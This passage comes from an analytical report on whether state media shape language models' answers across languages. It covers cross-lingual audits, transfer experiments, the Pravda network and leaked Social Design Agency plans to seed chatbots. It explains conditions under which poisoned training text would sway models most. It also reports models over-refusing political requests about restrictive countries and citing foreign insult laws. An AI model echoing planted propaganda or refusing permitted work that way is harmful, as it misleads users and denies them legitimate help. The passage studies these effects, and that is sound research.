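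A second possibility is that the model tailors its answers to what the likely asker would like to hear. *We're Cooked!* notes that giving a model a persona easily changes its position on territorial disputes. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the identities of supporters of various Argentine political movements and compared their answers in English, Spanish and French. Qwen-2.5's answers showed no clear difference between languages when it was given no identity, but they did differ with some of the identities. A stated identity can therefore shift answers more in one language than in another.

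An investigator could test whether a model is adapting to its audience by keeping the question and its language fixed and changing only what the prompt says about the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses this kind of design for political surveys. For China, one version of an English question could mention that the user is a civil servant in Beijing, and one version of a Chinese question could mention that the user is a retired teacher in Toronto. If the favourable answers vary with the stated user and not the language, the model is probably adapting to its audience. Waight and colleagues report no test of this kind, so this explanation remains open. Even if it is correct, state media could still have an influence, because a model has to learn from some text what a reader in Beijing is likely to believe.

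Uneven post-training could also produce a gap between languages. Developers may do more to train a model to give balanced answers in English than in Uzbek. Answers also differ between languages in places where the state doesn't control the press. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on Swiss referendum questions in four language versions. GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same answers in all four, while the answers of Mistral and Llama models often changed with the language. The differences between French and German answers didn't match the real voting differences between French-speaking and German-speaking cantons, so the models weren't simply reproducing local opinion.

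But uneven post-training is more likely to leave a slant from the corpus in place than to create one, so it doesn't explain why the less carefully trained answers would favour the government. The cross-national study includes small languages from free countries, such as Icelandic, Estonian and Latvian, and much larger ones from countries with little press freedom, such as Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. If poor post-training in small languages were the cause, the gap should follow language size more closely than press freedom. Waight and colleagues don't report that comparison, which would be worth making.

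Post-training can also make a model less willing to criticize particular governments in any language. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board asked ten models for political material, such as protest flyers, that criticized leaders in ten countries. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about freer countries. Some cited laws against insulting the king, although the requests came from Australia. This behaviour depends on the country in the request, so it needn't create a gap between languages, but it could if a model also uses the language to infer which country's laws apply.

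Judge error is the easiest of these explanations to test, and there is good evidence against it. Waight and colleagues had three research assistants label a sample of the pairs from the six-country audit, then used the majority labels to correct the model judges' results statistically. The corrected estimates were close to the originals. In the cross-national study, GPT-4o and Claude Opus judged the same Claude answers and reached very similar results. The Claude results were somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the local language, but the trend remained. Guey and colleagues had little need for a judge, because 92% of the responses in their study were direct choices from the list of options.

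Finally, the English answers might be the slanted ones, because English-language newspapers may be especially harsh on authoritarian governments. That would make answers in every other language look favorable by comparison. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the cross-national audit on 30% of the questions, replacing English with Spanish and then Chinese. The relationship with press freedom remained, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese as the baseline. Chinese was a demanding baseline because Chinese state media's sympathy for other authoritarian governments should shrink the gap.

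The researchers also asked about the United States and China in all 37 languages. Answers to these placebo questions mostly showed no relationship with press freedom, although models were somewhat warmer towards China in the languages of unfree countries. This suggests that models aren't just more flattering in general in those languages. Both checks make it unlikely that a peculiarity of English caused the main result, but they can't show which answers are neutral. Foreign reporting about Turkmenistan in both English and Spanish may be harsher than the facts justify, in which case a fair answer in Turkmen would be counted as favourable to the government.

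### More favourable than what?

A win for the Chinese answer means only that the judge found it more favourable than the English one. If the English answer calls a local election a sham and the Chinese answer says the election had serious irregularities, the Chinese answer wins even though it is also critical.

An investigator has to score each answer separately to find out whether it is favourable in itself. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses this approach to compare DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. GPT-4o rates every answer for signs of Chinese state propaganda, and a person checks some of the ratings. Such scores depend heavily on how propaganda is defined. Comparing two answers directly avoids this problem, so it is best to report both the scores and the comparison.

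A favourable answer may also be true. An answer that credits China's government with reducing poverty is more favourable than one that leaves this out, and it may be more complete. The judges in these audits don't check facts, and many of the questions, such as whether someone is a great leader, have no factual answer.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the accuracy of 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China social media users had spread. It found that the chatbots were more likely to repeat the claims in Mandarin. Ten claims are a small sample, and five of them concern Taiwan. Several of the chatbots search the web, so a false claim in a Mandarin answer may have come from a page the chatbot had just retrieved.

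## How far the effect carries into other languages

China's scripted news is in Chinese, but it could also affect a model's answers in Japanese or English. That depends on transfer, which is how much of what a model learns from text in one language appears in its answers in another. The difference between a model's answers in two languages doesn't measure transfer, because a weak influence that stays in Chinese can produce the same difference as a strong influence that mostly carries over to English.

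### What a language gap implies

Suppose official text makes a model's answers in Chinese more favourable by an amount *d* on some scale, and a fraction *t* of that change carries over into English. If nothing else differs between the languages, then

gap = d − td = (1 − t)d

A 10-point gap could mean that official text shifted the Chinese answers by 10 points and the English ones not at all, or that it shifted the Chinese answers by 40 points and the English ones by 30. Either way, if official text caused the gap, its effect did not fully carry over into English. In the study by Guey and colleagues, switching from English to Mandarin moved the models towards China about as much as a model's country of origin did. If official text caused most of that shift, much of its effect must be limited to Chinese.

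The absence of a gap between languages is harder to interpret, because official text might have had no effect on a model or might have affected its answers equally in every language. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports that four models rarely changed their positions when the researchers switched from English to French, Russian or Simplified Chinese. The paper treats this as a sign that the models' preferences are robust, but the result is consistent with either explanation. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could also hide the gap and leave the slant by having its chatbot translate every question behind the scenes.

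In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) changed models' views in one language to see whether they also changed in others, using English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They first gave 15 models the 239 European policy statements that Ceron and colleagues had used, and kept the six models whose answers stayed consistent when the wording changed. Overall, these models' opinions hardly differed between languages, although they supported environmental protection somewhat more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

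The researchers then trained two of the models to take more left-wing or right-wing positions, using only English material from party manifestos. The models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages, so for these models the small gap reflects strong transfer and not separate opinions that happen to agree. But the training rewarded the models directly for agreeing or disagreeing with political statements, which is different from pretraining on news. The five languages also share an alphabet and many words, so the result may not apply to Chinese and English.

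### Chinese scripted news in eight languages

Waight and colleagues tested for transfer to other languages in their continued-pretraining experiment. They asked the original Llama 2 and the copy they had trained on scripted news the same 144 questions about China in eight languages, and compared the two models' answers.

The answers became more favourable most often in Simplified Chinese, the script of the added articles. Among the other languages, the effect was largest in Traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean. It was smaller in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. The training also made the English answers more favourable, though less so than the Chinese ones. Traditional Chinese and Japanese again showed the largest spillover when the researchers trained a quarter as many weights. The effect also spread to other languages when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, so it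 is not specific to Llama 2.

The smaller effects are uncertain. With 144 questions, the margin of error around a win rate of 50% is about 8 percentage points, so a win rate of 55% in Spanish, for example, could easily be due to chance.

The tests in the six languages other than Chinese and English also lack a control, because the researchers questioned only the copy trained on scripted news. In Chinese and English, they questioned all three further-trained copies, and even the one trained on ordinary Chinese web pages became more favourable to China. Some of the shift in Japanese may therefore come from training on any Chinese text. Asking the other two copies the same questions in Japanese would show how much.

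### Shared tokens

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* attributes the pattern to shared tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The model learns a list of values, called an embedding, for each token. If two languages use the same token, training on one language changes an embedding that the other also uses.

Chinese and Japanese use the same characters for "government" (政府) and "democracy" (民主). The Korean and Vietnamese words for "government", *jeongbu* and *chính phủ*, come from the same Chinese root, but each language spells its word in its own alphabet, so a model gets little help from the common origin. Even Traditional and Simplified Chinese don't overlap completely. For example, Xi Jinping's surname is 习 in Simplified and 習 in Traditional.

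An earlier study supports this idea. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) found that vocabulary overlap between two languages was a key predictor of whether a model answered factual questions consistently in both. This was a correlation, and languages that share vocabulary tend to be similar in other ways that could also explain the consistency.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested the cause directly. They pretrained small models from scratch on two languages at a time and added 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language, from never to 1,000 times. Then they tested the models with multiple-choice questions and fitted the equation

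accuracy in A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

Here N_A and N_B are how many times a fact appeared in languages A and B, and α is the accuracy with no exposure. The transfer score is 100 × β_B / β_A. A score of 100% means that exposure to a fact in language B helps a model answer in language A as much as exposure in A does, and 0% means it doesn't help at all.

For English and Arabic, the score averaged over both directions was 0.9% in a model with 360 million weights and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. Even the larger model needed about 17 readings of a fact in one language to match one reading in the other.

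To separate the effect of tokens from that of grammar, culture and everything else, Gaber and colleagues then trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each token had a different number in the second copy. Transfer disappeared, with a score of −2.6%, which is effectively zero given the noise in the measurement. When matching tokens were made to share 20% of their embedding, the score rose to 8.6%, and at 50% it reached 82.7%. Making the embeddings identical only at the start gave a score of 78.6%, because training gradually pushed them apart.

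Shared tokens help little unless they also share a meaning. The researchers replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the smaller model's score from 0.9% to 12.6%. A shuffled dictionary, which gave each Arabic word an unrelated English one, raised it only to 3.0%. Spelling the Arabic words in Latin letters didn't help.

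This fits the large spillover into Japanese, since most of the characters it shares with Chinese have similar meanings in both languages. But a score of 12.6% is low, so shared tokens can't be the only factor in spillover between real languages.

It is less clear why Llama 2 also became more favourable to China in English, which shares few tokens with Chinese. This may be partly because a win rate doesn't measure the size of a change, so weak transfer could alter the result of many comparisons. A general attitude towards China may also carry over more easily than the name of a company that sells bicycles, because the model can express an attitude in many ways, but none of these experiments tested this by comparing facts with attitudes.

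### Facts that only one language contains

Transfer of real facts is similarly weak in continued pretraining. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model with 572 million weights trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. For one version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned any of the subjects of 500 test facts, so the model could learn about those subjects only from English.

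The test offered five similar answers in Persian, and the researchers recorded which one the model gave the highest probability. The original English model was right 26.0% of the time. Training on the full Persian text raised this to 46.6%, but training on the text without its sentences about the subjects raised it only to 32.4%. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference. So roughly 70% of the improvement depended on the Persian sentences about the subjects.

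Facts about well-known subjects transferred best. Of the facts the model got right in English, it also got about half right in Persian when the English text mentioned the subject between 100,000 and 10 million times. When the English text mentioned the subject fewer than 1,000 times, the model did little better than one never trained on Persian.

If attitudes transfer between languages as facts do, official text about a head of state should carry over more than official text about a provincial court. The comparison is imperfect, because Oji and colleagues studied transfer from English into a language with less text. Attitudes in a government's Uzbek text would have to transfer in the opposite direction, into a language in which the model has already learned a lot from other sources.

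### Language regions and English as a pivot

Waight and colleagues mention two other mechanisms. One comes from Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found regions of a model's weights that matter mainly for particular families of languages. If training on Chinese news mostly changes the weights that the model uses for Chinese, the effect on other languages should be small. This could explain the strong effect in Traditional Chinese, but it explains the effect in Japanese less well because Japanese belongs to a different language family. A model might still group Japanese with Chinese because of their shared characters. The experiment can't separate this mechanism from the effect of shared tokens.

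The other mechanism would make transfer easier. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) presents evidence that models trained mostly on English use it as an internal pivot, so the concepts they form while processing another language are closest to English ones. A change to those concepts should affect answers in every language. But if this were the main way Chinese news affected other languages, answers in Spanish should have shifted about as much as those in Japanese, and answers in English should have shifted most. The pattern in Llama 2 suggests that the pivot matters less than the script.

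The pivot may matter more in post-training, which would help explain why English-only training had an effect in all five languages that Weeber and colleagues studied. Many national preferences may also come from post-training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares models from seven developers before and after post-training. In six of the seven, post-training widened the differences in how favourably the model treated various countries. For the Chinese model Qwen, the standard deviation between countries rose from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. In English, post-training made models from all three Western developers less favourable to China and models from three of the four Chinese developers more favourable.

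That is good evidence that post-training strongly affects a model's overall preferences, but weaker evidence about the gap between languages. After post-training, five of the seven models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but this wasn't statistically distinguishable from the trend before post-training. The corpus could therefore still be the source of the gap, even if post-training largely determines how favourable a model is on average.

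### Whether larger models transfer more

A larger model might connect its languages better. In Gaber and colleagues' English–Arabic test, the score rose from 0.9% to 5.9% as the model grew about twentyfold. With two copies of English, however, neither the smaller nor the larger model showed any transfer. Larger models may make better use of the tokens that real language pairs share, such as digits and foreign names, but the researchers didn't test that explanation.

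Some earlier work found that knowledge gaps between languages narrow in larger models. Gaber and colleagues think their results differ because of how transfer is measured. A larger model learns more facts in every language, so its accuracy rises even if nothing transfers. Their score avoids this problem by dividing the benefit of reading a fact in the other language by the benefit of reading it in the same one. Goldman and colleagues (2025), cited by Oji and colleagues, also found that larger models recalled more facts without transferring them much better. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) report that even large reasoning models struggle to transfer knowledge between scripts.

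Commercial models are probably much larger than 7 billion weights, so these experiments can't rule out better transfer between languages in them. The audits show no sign of it, since GPT-4o and Claude Opus had larger gaps between Chinese and English than GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet. If larger models transferred more, their gaps should be smaller, unless official text also affected their Chinese answers more strongly.

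Gaps between languages also remain in models from 2026. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 112 languages, how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, half of them pro-Russian and half pro-Ukrainian. The balance is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average balance favored Ukraine in every language, but it ranged from −70 in Ukrainian to −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. It was −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −54 in Swedish.

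People tended to view Russia more favourably in countries whose languages produced more pro-Russian balances (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). These countries also tended to give less aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). Chupilkin suggests that each side's messages may spread into web text in other languages and from there into the models, but didn't examine any training data.

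A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that a model with very weak command of a language may give every statement a similar score, which moves the balance towards zero and makes the model look more pro-Russian. This could explain the Sango result. It could also raise the correlation with aid, because rich countries give more aid and models tend to handle their languages better. It can't explain the results for Russian or Mandarin, which each have hundreds of millions of pages in FineWeb2.

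### Three conditions for strong influence

If transfer is weak, a government's influence depends largely on its share of the text in each language. Waight and colleagues propose that an institution will influence a model most if it publishes a large amount of a particular kind of content, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training text and mostly confined to the institution's country. Their vaccine study supports the part about confinement, but they present the three conditions together as a hypothesis.

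The table applies the conditions to three languages, using the page counts of Li and colleagues for FineWeb and FineWeb2.

| Condition | Uyghur | Russian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much content from controlled outlets | 10% of pages, but only about 17,000 | 0.9% of pages, or about 6.6 million | 0.18% of pages in mid-2025, from many governments |
| Consistent wording | Likely within each government's outlets | Not measured | Likely for official translations |
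| Scarce in training text | Yes | No | No |
| Confined to one country | Most speakers, but not all publishers | No | No |

An investigator should count pages by publisher before applying the 70% rule to a language with an active exile press. Uyghur, for example, looks like the strongest case because most of its speakers live in China and a few outlets can supply a large share of the text, but the US-funded Radio Free Asia also publishes in Uyghur and reports critically on China's treatment of Uyghurs.

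Because there are so few Uyghur pages, a model answering in Uyghur may also have to rely on what it learned in other languages. Uyghurs in China write their language in an Arabic-based script, so it shares few tokens with Chinese. Gaber and colleagues' results suggest that little would carry over from Chinese official text or from critical reporting in English, so the few Uyghur pages that exist could matter a great deal.

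Russian meets only the volume condition. Russia's state outlets publish a lot, but millions of Russian speakers live in other countries, and exiled journalists also write in Russian, so the hypothesis predicts a moderate effect. Chupilkin's results fit this prediction because the models sided with Ukraine even in Russian, but much less strongly than in Ukrainian. But Russian laws against criticizing the war could produce the same difference by removing such criticism, even without state media.

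English meets neither part of the condition about language. A government would struggle to dominate English text about its own president, because newspapers all over the world write about presidents in English. It might dominate English text on a subject that few others cover, such as a minor official or a development project.

### State media in English

Governments also publish in English, and this text can affect answers in English without any transfer between languages. Li and colleagues found 8.3 million English pages from Russian state media in the corpora they searched, compared with 6.2 million in all other languages. For Chinese state media, they found 2.4 million pages in English and 0.4 million in other languages, though the second figure may leave out Xinhua's Chinese-language articles. These counts include repeated pages. If the two countries' English pages repeat as often as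 English state-media pages do on average, the English figures without repeats would be closer to 2.2 million for Russia and 0.6 million for China.

This text complicates comparisons that use English as the baseline. If English-language state media make the English answers more favourable by an amount *e*, then

gap = (1 − t)d − e

When a government publishes more in English, it narrows the gap between a model's answers in English and in the country's own language, even though its total influence on the model has grown. Anyone who treats the English answer as free of state influence will therefore underestimate that influence.

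The gap could even reverse. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek Chat scored 40 percentage points lower in English than in Chinese on a test about Taiwan's sovereignty. The study suggests that the developer may have deliberately trained the model on English-language state media such as CGTN and China Daily, or tuned its English answers to fit China's propaganda for foreigners, but calls this speculative. The training corpus alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because those outlets' articles make up a tiny share of English text and other developers that train on English web pages collect them too. Post-training is a more likely cause, and comparing the model with its base version would help to test this.

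Researchers could measure *t* for official news by translating scripted Chinese articles into English. They would train one copy of a model on the Chinese articles and another on the translations, then ask both copies about China in English. If the Chinese articles shifted the answers by 3 points and the translations by 12, the Chinese articles would have a quarter of the translations' effect on English answers.

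## What the Pravda network is and whether it was built for chatbots

The "Pravda" network is a group of automated websites that republish an enormous amount of pro-Russian material in many languages. *Pravda* is Russian for "truth", and the network is separate from the Soviet newspaper of the same name. No plan or instruction from the people who run the sites has become public, so researchers have had to infer the network's purpose from how the sites work and when they appeared. Journalists nevertheless often cite the network as proof that Russia is deliberately seeding language models with this material.

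### How the network grew

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *PORTAL KOMBAT* (2024) describes 193 sites on shared infrastructure. The oldest group, 147 sites created from 2013 onwards, carried mostly harmless news about Russian and Ukrainian towns, such as sports results and festivals. Between April and December 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian cities. Five sites with "pravda" in their addresses followed in June 2023, one each for France, the German-speaking countries, Poland and Spain, and one for both Britain and the United States.

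These sites publish no original articles. Software copies text from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates it where necessary. One French article, copied from the state agency TASS, mistranslated the surname of France's foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "the Column". The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in under three months in 2023. That November they averaged about 31,000 visits each, or roughly three per new article if they were still publishing at the same rate.

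The network then spread to Africa, Asia and the Middle East. The American Sunlight Project (ASP), a Washington group that studies disinformation, counted 182 addresses in early 2025. They belonged to only 97 distinct sites, because the operators kept moving sites to new addresses and leaving the old ones in place. NewsGuard's count, which Lawfare repeats, is about 150. These totals differ mainly because the researchers counted different things, so they don't show that the network shrank from 193 sites to 97. ASP's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) lists sites aimed at NATO, Emmanuel Macron and Basque speakers, as well as at countries.

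The Czech site Centrum.cz names the Pravda network's founder as Yevgeny Shevchenko, a Crimean who worked in web development and search engine optimization (getting pages to rank highly in search results). The EU sanctioned him in July 2025.

### The figure of 3.6 million articles

Many reports give the network's output as 3.6 million articles in 2024. The number comes from ASP, which chose ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in January or February 2025. The average was 213.4 articles, which gives

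213.4 × 97 × 365/2 ≈ 3.8 million a year

ASP reports "more than 3.6 million", apparently because it multiplied by 95 sites instead of 97. The small sample matters much more than this error. A single site, in Serbian, published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, and without it the estimate would fall to about 2 million. The sample also missed some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together, so ASP thinks its estimate is too low.

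The 3.6 million figure is also a yearly rate based on a few days in 2025, but NewsGuard's report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), presents it as a count for 2024. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, later counted articles directly, and its *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* gives a total of just over 3.7 million for the network's whole output. If 3.6 million of those had appeared in 2024, that would hardly leave room for the 152,464 that VIGINUM counted in the summer of 2023 alone. Unless DFRLab missed many older articles, the real number for 2024 must be lower.

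The German edition suggests that the pace has also changed since. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, found that the edition had published over 800,000 articles in three years, according to Centrum.cz. That averages about 730 a day, but in June 2026 it was publishing only about 100 a day. The figure of 3.6 million articles a year for the whole network is therefore best treated as out of date. About 80% of the German edition's sources were Telegram channels, some belonging to state media such as RT and others with names like "Lame Duck".

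### Why researchers suspect chatbots are the target

The main argument that the network was built for chatbots is that its sites seem useless to people. They have no search function, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails. ASP cites an estimate that the American site had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds. At the publishing rate ASP measured the next month, that is more than 50 articles per visit. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. An operator who wanted human readers would presumably fix the pages and advertise them, so ASP thinks the intended audience is probably crawlers. It called this technique "LLM grooming".

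ASP wrote only that the network "may have been" built to flood language models, and it listed two other motives that could also apply. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people, including Wikipedia editors, come across their material by chance. They might also want readers to see the same claim in several places, since people are more inclined to believe what they have heard before.

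Others are more certain. Sadeghi and Blachez write that NewsGuard has "confirmed" that the network deliberately targets chatbots, and Bews concluded that the German articles are meant mainly for chatbots. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) calls it "almost certain" that the network was meant for chatbots, and points out that the English site gives crawlers a sitemap, a list of all its pages.

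NewsGuard's most direct evidence is a remark by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who makes propaganda in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan's known work is for a different operation. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) describes files from his computers that hackers published in November 2026. The files place him in the team behind Storm-1516, a campaign of fake news sites and manipulated videos that Western authorities link to Russian military intelligence. Centrum.cz repeats a suggestion that he may also have had a part in Pravda's influence on AI, but gives no evidence for it. His remark shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists by early 2025, but it is little evidence of why someone else started the Pravda sites in 2023.

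### Search engines as the simpler explanation

ASP also argues from timing, because the first "pravda" address dates from February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, since the operators had already used nearly the same template and the same copying method for the 41 Ukrainian sites in 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT came out, and had been running local news portals since 2013. They may have acquired a new purpose since then, but the five Western sites look like an extension of their existing business.

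Nearly every feature that suggests seeding also fits an attempt to rank highly in search engines. Site owners publish sitemaps mainly for search engines, and having many pages gives a site more chances to match an unusual query. VIGINUM found that the French site didn't appear among the first results for general terms such as "France Ukraine", but in October 2023 it was the top Google result for "leader palestine syndicate". VIGINUM's report discusses search optimization at some length and doesn't mention chatbots. Shevchenko's background also suggests that the aim was to rank highly in search engines.

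The heavy duplication is another reason for doubt, because developers usually remove most copies before training, though translations would survive. ASP acknowledges that it doesn't know how thoroughly developers remove duplicates. The operators may not know either, and they could have targeted chatbots even if the plan was a bad one.

The network also gives blocked outlets another way to reach readers, since its copies of their articles are available where the originals may not be. DFRLab found that the network's most frequent sources include RT and other Russian outlets, many of them under sanctions or restrictions in the EU, the United States or Canada. This purpose doesn't require chatbots, but readers do have to find the copies, and few people visit the Pravda sites. Links on other sites could lead readers to them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and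 X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and user-written notes on X cite the network.

Search manipulation best explains the network's beginnings because it requires no assumption about what the operators expected from chatbots. Even if they were targeting only search engines, a page that ranks well for an obscure query can end up in the answer of a chatbot that searches the web. By 2025, after so much press coverage, the operators must at least have known this could happen.

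Comparing archived versions of the sites from before and after 2023 could provide better evidence of intent. A change that helps AI crawlers but not search rankings, such as adding an llms.txt file, would be hard to explain unless the operators were targeting chatbots.

### The Social Design Agency's plans

The evidence of intent is much clearer for another Russian organization, the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm under American, British and EU sanctions for running influence campaigns. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 leaked SDA files for Bloomberg. The files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include project plans and screenshots of chats. European officials and researchers believe they are genuine, and Bloomberg used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the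 screenshots had existed. In the chats, an official in Russia's presidential administration discusses money and approvals. None of the accounts discussed here, including Bloomberg's, connects the SDA with Pravda.

One proposal, from April 2026, was to copy Wikipedia for readers in Armenia, which had an election scheduled for June 7. Editors would then add pro-Russian material to the most-read pages. One page was to accuse a leading politician of invented crimes. The site was expected to draw 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

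At least part of such a project existed. Bloomberg found three sites with pages about Armenia copied from the Russian-language Wikipedia, and their internet provider suspended them on June 9. But someone had registered the sites in January, before the date of the proposal. Their connection to the SDA is also indirect. For example, a media group that works with the agency credited pictures to one of them. The sites could be an early version of the project or a related one.

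Only the German project mentions AI training, and reporters who saw the files give different accounts of it. The first column below gives Bloomberg's account. The second comes from *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026), which quotes the plan. The third gives the German news portal T-Online's account, as summarized in osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*.

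| | Baker and Bengani | Laine and colleagues | T-Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 pages | Created | Already in the database | The project's intended size |
| Websites | Not named | Servers running, "web shells" created | Servers running, sites in preparation |
| Monthly editing | 100 articles for search engines | Not given | 500 articles, and 200 optimized for search engines |
| AI | "Train" six platforms a month | An "AI-driven" knowledge base | Train platforms such as ChatGPT |

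The wording that Laine and colleagues quote suggests that the agency had filled a database with over 200,000 pages and set up empty websites to display them. This would mostly reconcile the first two rows. Filling the database may not have taken much work, since anyone can download Wikipedia. It is unclear whether the public, or a crawler, could ever open the pages. The editing targets don't match, perhaps because the reporters read different documents or saw the plan at different stages.

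It is also unclear what "training" six platforms a month would involve. The agency can't train ChatGPT itself. It could publish edited articles and hope that OpenAI collects them, but then it couldn't know whether it had met a monthly target. Perhaps employees were supposed to paste articles into chatbots, but that would normally affect what other users see only if the chatbot's developer later trained on those conversations.

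The targets may have served more to impress the SDA's clients than to influence chatbots. The files contain many performance figures, including a claim that a false story about the Ukrainian president buying apartments in Dubai had 86 million views. Laine and colleagues quote a message whose sender argues that taking part in more influence campaigns strengthens Russia's image as a global power. An agency with clients like these has good reason to report large numbers whether or not its campaigns change anyone's mind.

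The same incentive could explain Pravda, since a small team with cheap software could show its sponsors millions of articles. ASP doesn't include this among its three motives, and the only evidence for it comes from a different organization. Still, it would explain the most puzzling fact about the network, which is that someone has kept publishing for years to almost no readers.

The files show that a contractor working with the Russian presidential administration wanted to influence chatbots by January 2026, but they don't measure whether any chatbot's answers changed. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the foundation that supports Wikipedia, told Bloomberg that copies of the encyclopedia rarely last because they can't keep their information up to date. But Russia has one established copy, Ruwiki, which calls the massacre of civilians in Bucha a "provocation". It is openly Russian and has operated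 since 2023, so models may well learn more from it than from anything the SDA has planned.

### Other governments

Israel is the most explicit example outside Russia. In 2025 the American firm Clock Tower X registered with the US Justice Department as a foreign agent working for Israel. Its contract reportedly included websites and content intended to influence the results of conversations with GPT. This is a more direct statement of purpose than anything published about Pravda, but, like the SDA's plan, it doesn't show that the work had any effect.

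For China, DFRLab examined a network that Google named Glassbridge in 2024. Public relations firms in the network distribute state media through sites that look like independent news outlets. These sites load their articles with a program that runs in the browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such programs, so the pages it saved had no article text. The network's designers were evidently not thinking about training data.

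Some press releases on the same sites load normally and do reach the archive. When DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of one, about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq war, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The text may have come from Glassbridge or from PR Newswire, a commercial service that had also distributed it. A government that wants to get a text into training data may do better with an ordinary paid press release than with a covert network.

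### Whether the pages reach a training corpus

DFRLab found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from Pravda's main English-language site by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. The earlier figure may be too low, because the site used a different address until 2024 and a search for only the new address would miss older pages. Even so, Common Crawl has clearly begun to collect the network on a large scale. It still has at most about a sixth of the English site's articles, which DFRLab separately counted at 257,800.

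Forty thousand pages would have made up only 0.002% of a monthly crawl of two billion pages, even if all of them had been in it. By Li and colleagues' count, FineWeb has roughly 2.2 million different English pages from Russian state media. The Pravda pages equal about 2% of that number, and FineWeb's filters would probably have removed some of them. Much of Pravda's text also comes from those same state outlets, so a model trained on the archive would learn similar material even without the network.

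Developers filter Common Crawl before training on it, and nobody seems to have published a count of Pravda pages in a filtered corpus. CulturaX is older than the "pravda" sites, and FineWeb2 covers only their first year. But FineWeb's English crawls run to 2025, and Olmo 3's corpus is also public, so an investigator could search both for the addresses that VIGINUM and ASP have listed. The older Russian-language sites would be worth including, because Common Crawl could have been collecting their pages since 2013 and nearly all the discussion of chatbots ignores them.

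DFRLab couldn't test whether Llama had memorized Pravda articles, because the model's training text ended in December 2023, so it tested two other Russian sources. Llama completed an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl, a web archive, had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab also tried articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for imitating Western news sites. Llama couldn't reproduce any of them, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

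DFRLab takes the second result to mean that text in the archive doesn't necessarily reach a model. That is true in general, but a model's failure to reproduce a text doesn't show that it wasn't trained on it, since models fail to reproduce most of their training data. The contrast between the two results does suggest that many copies of one article are more likely to leave a recognizable trace than thousands of different articles saved once each. It doesn't support DFRLab's prediction that Pravda's presence in the archive will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers. Testing that prediction would require adding Pravda pages to a training corpus in realistic proportions and comparing the answers.

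### What 250 documents can do

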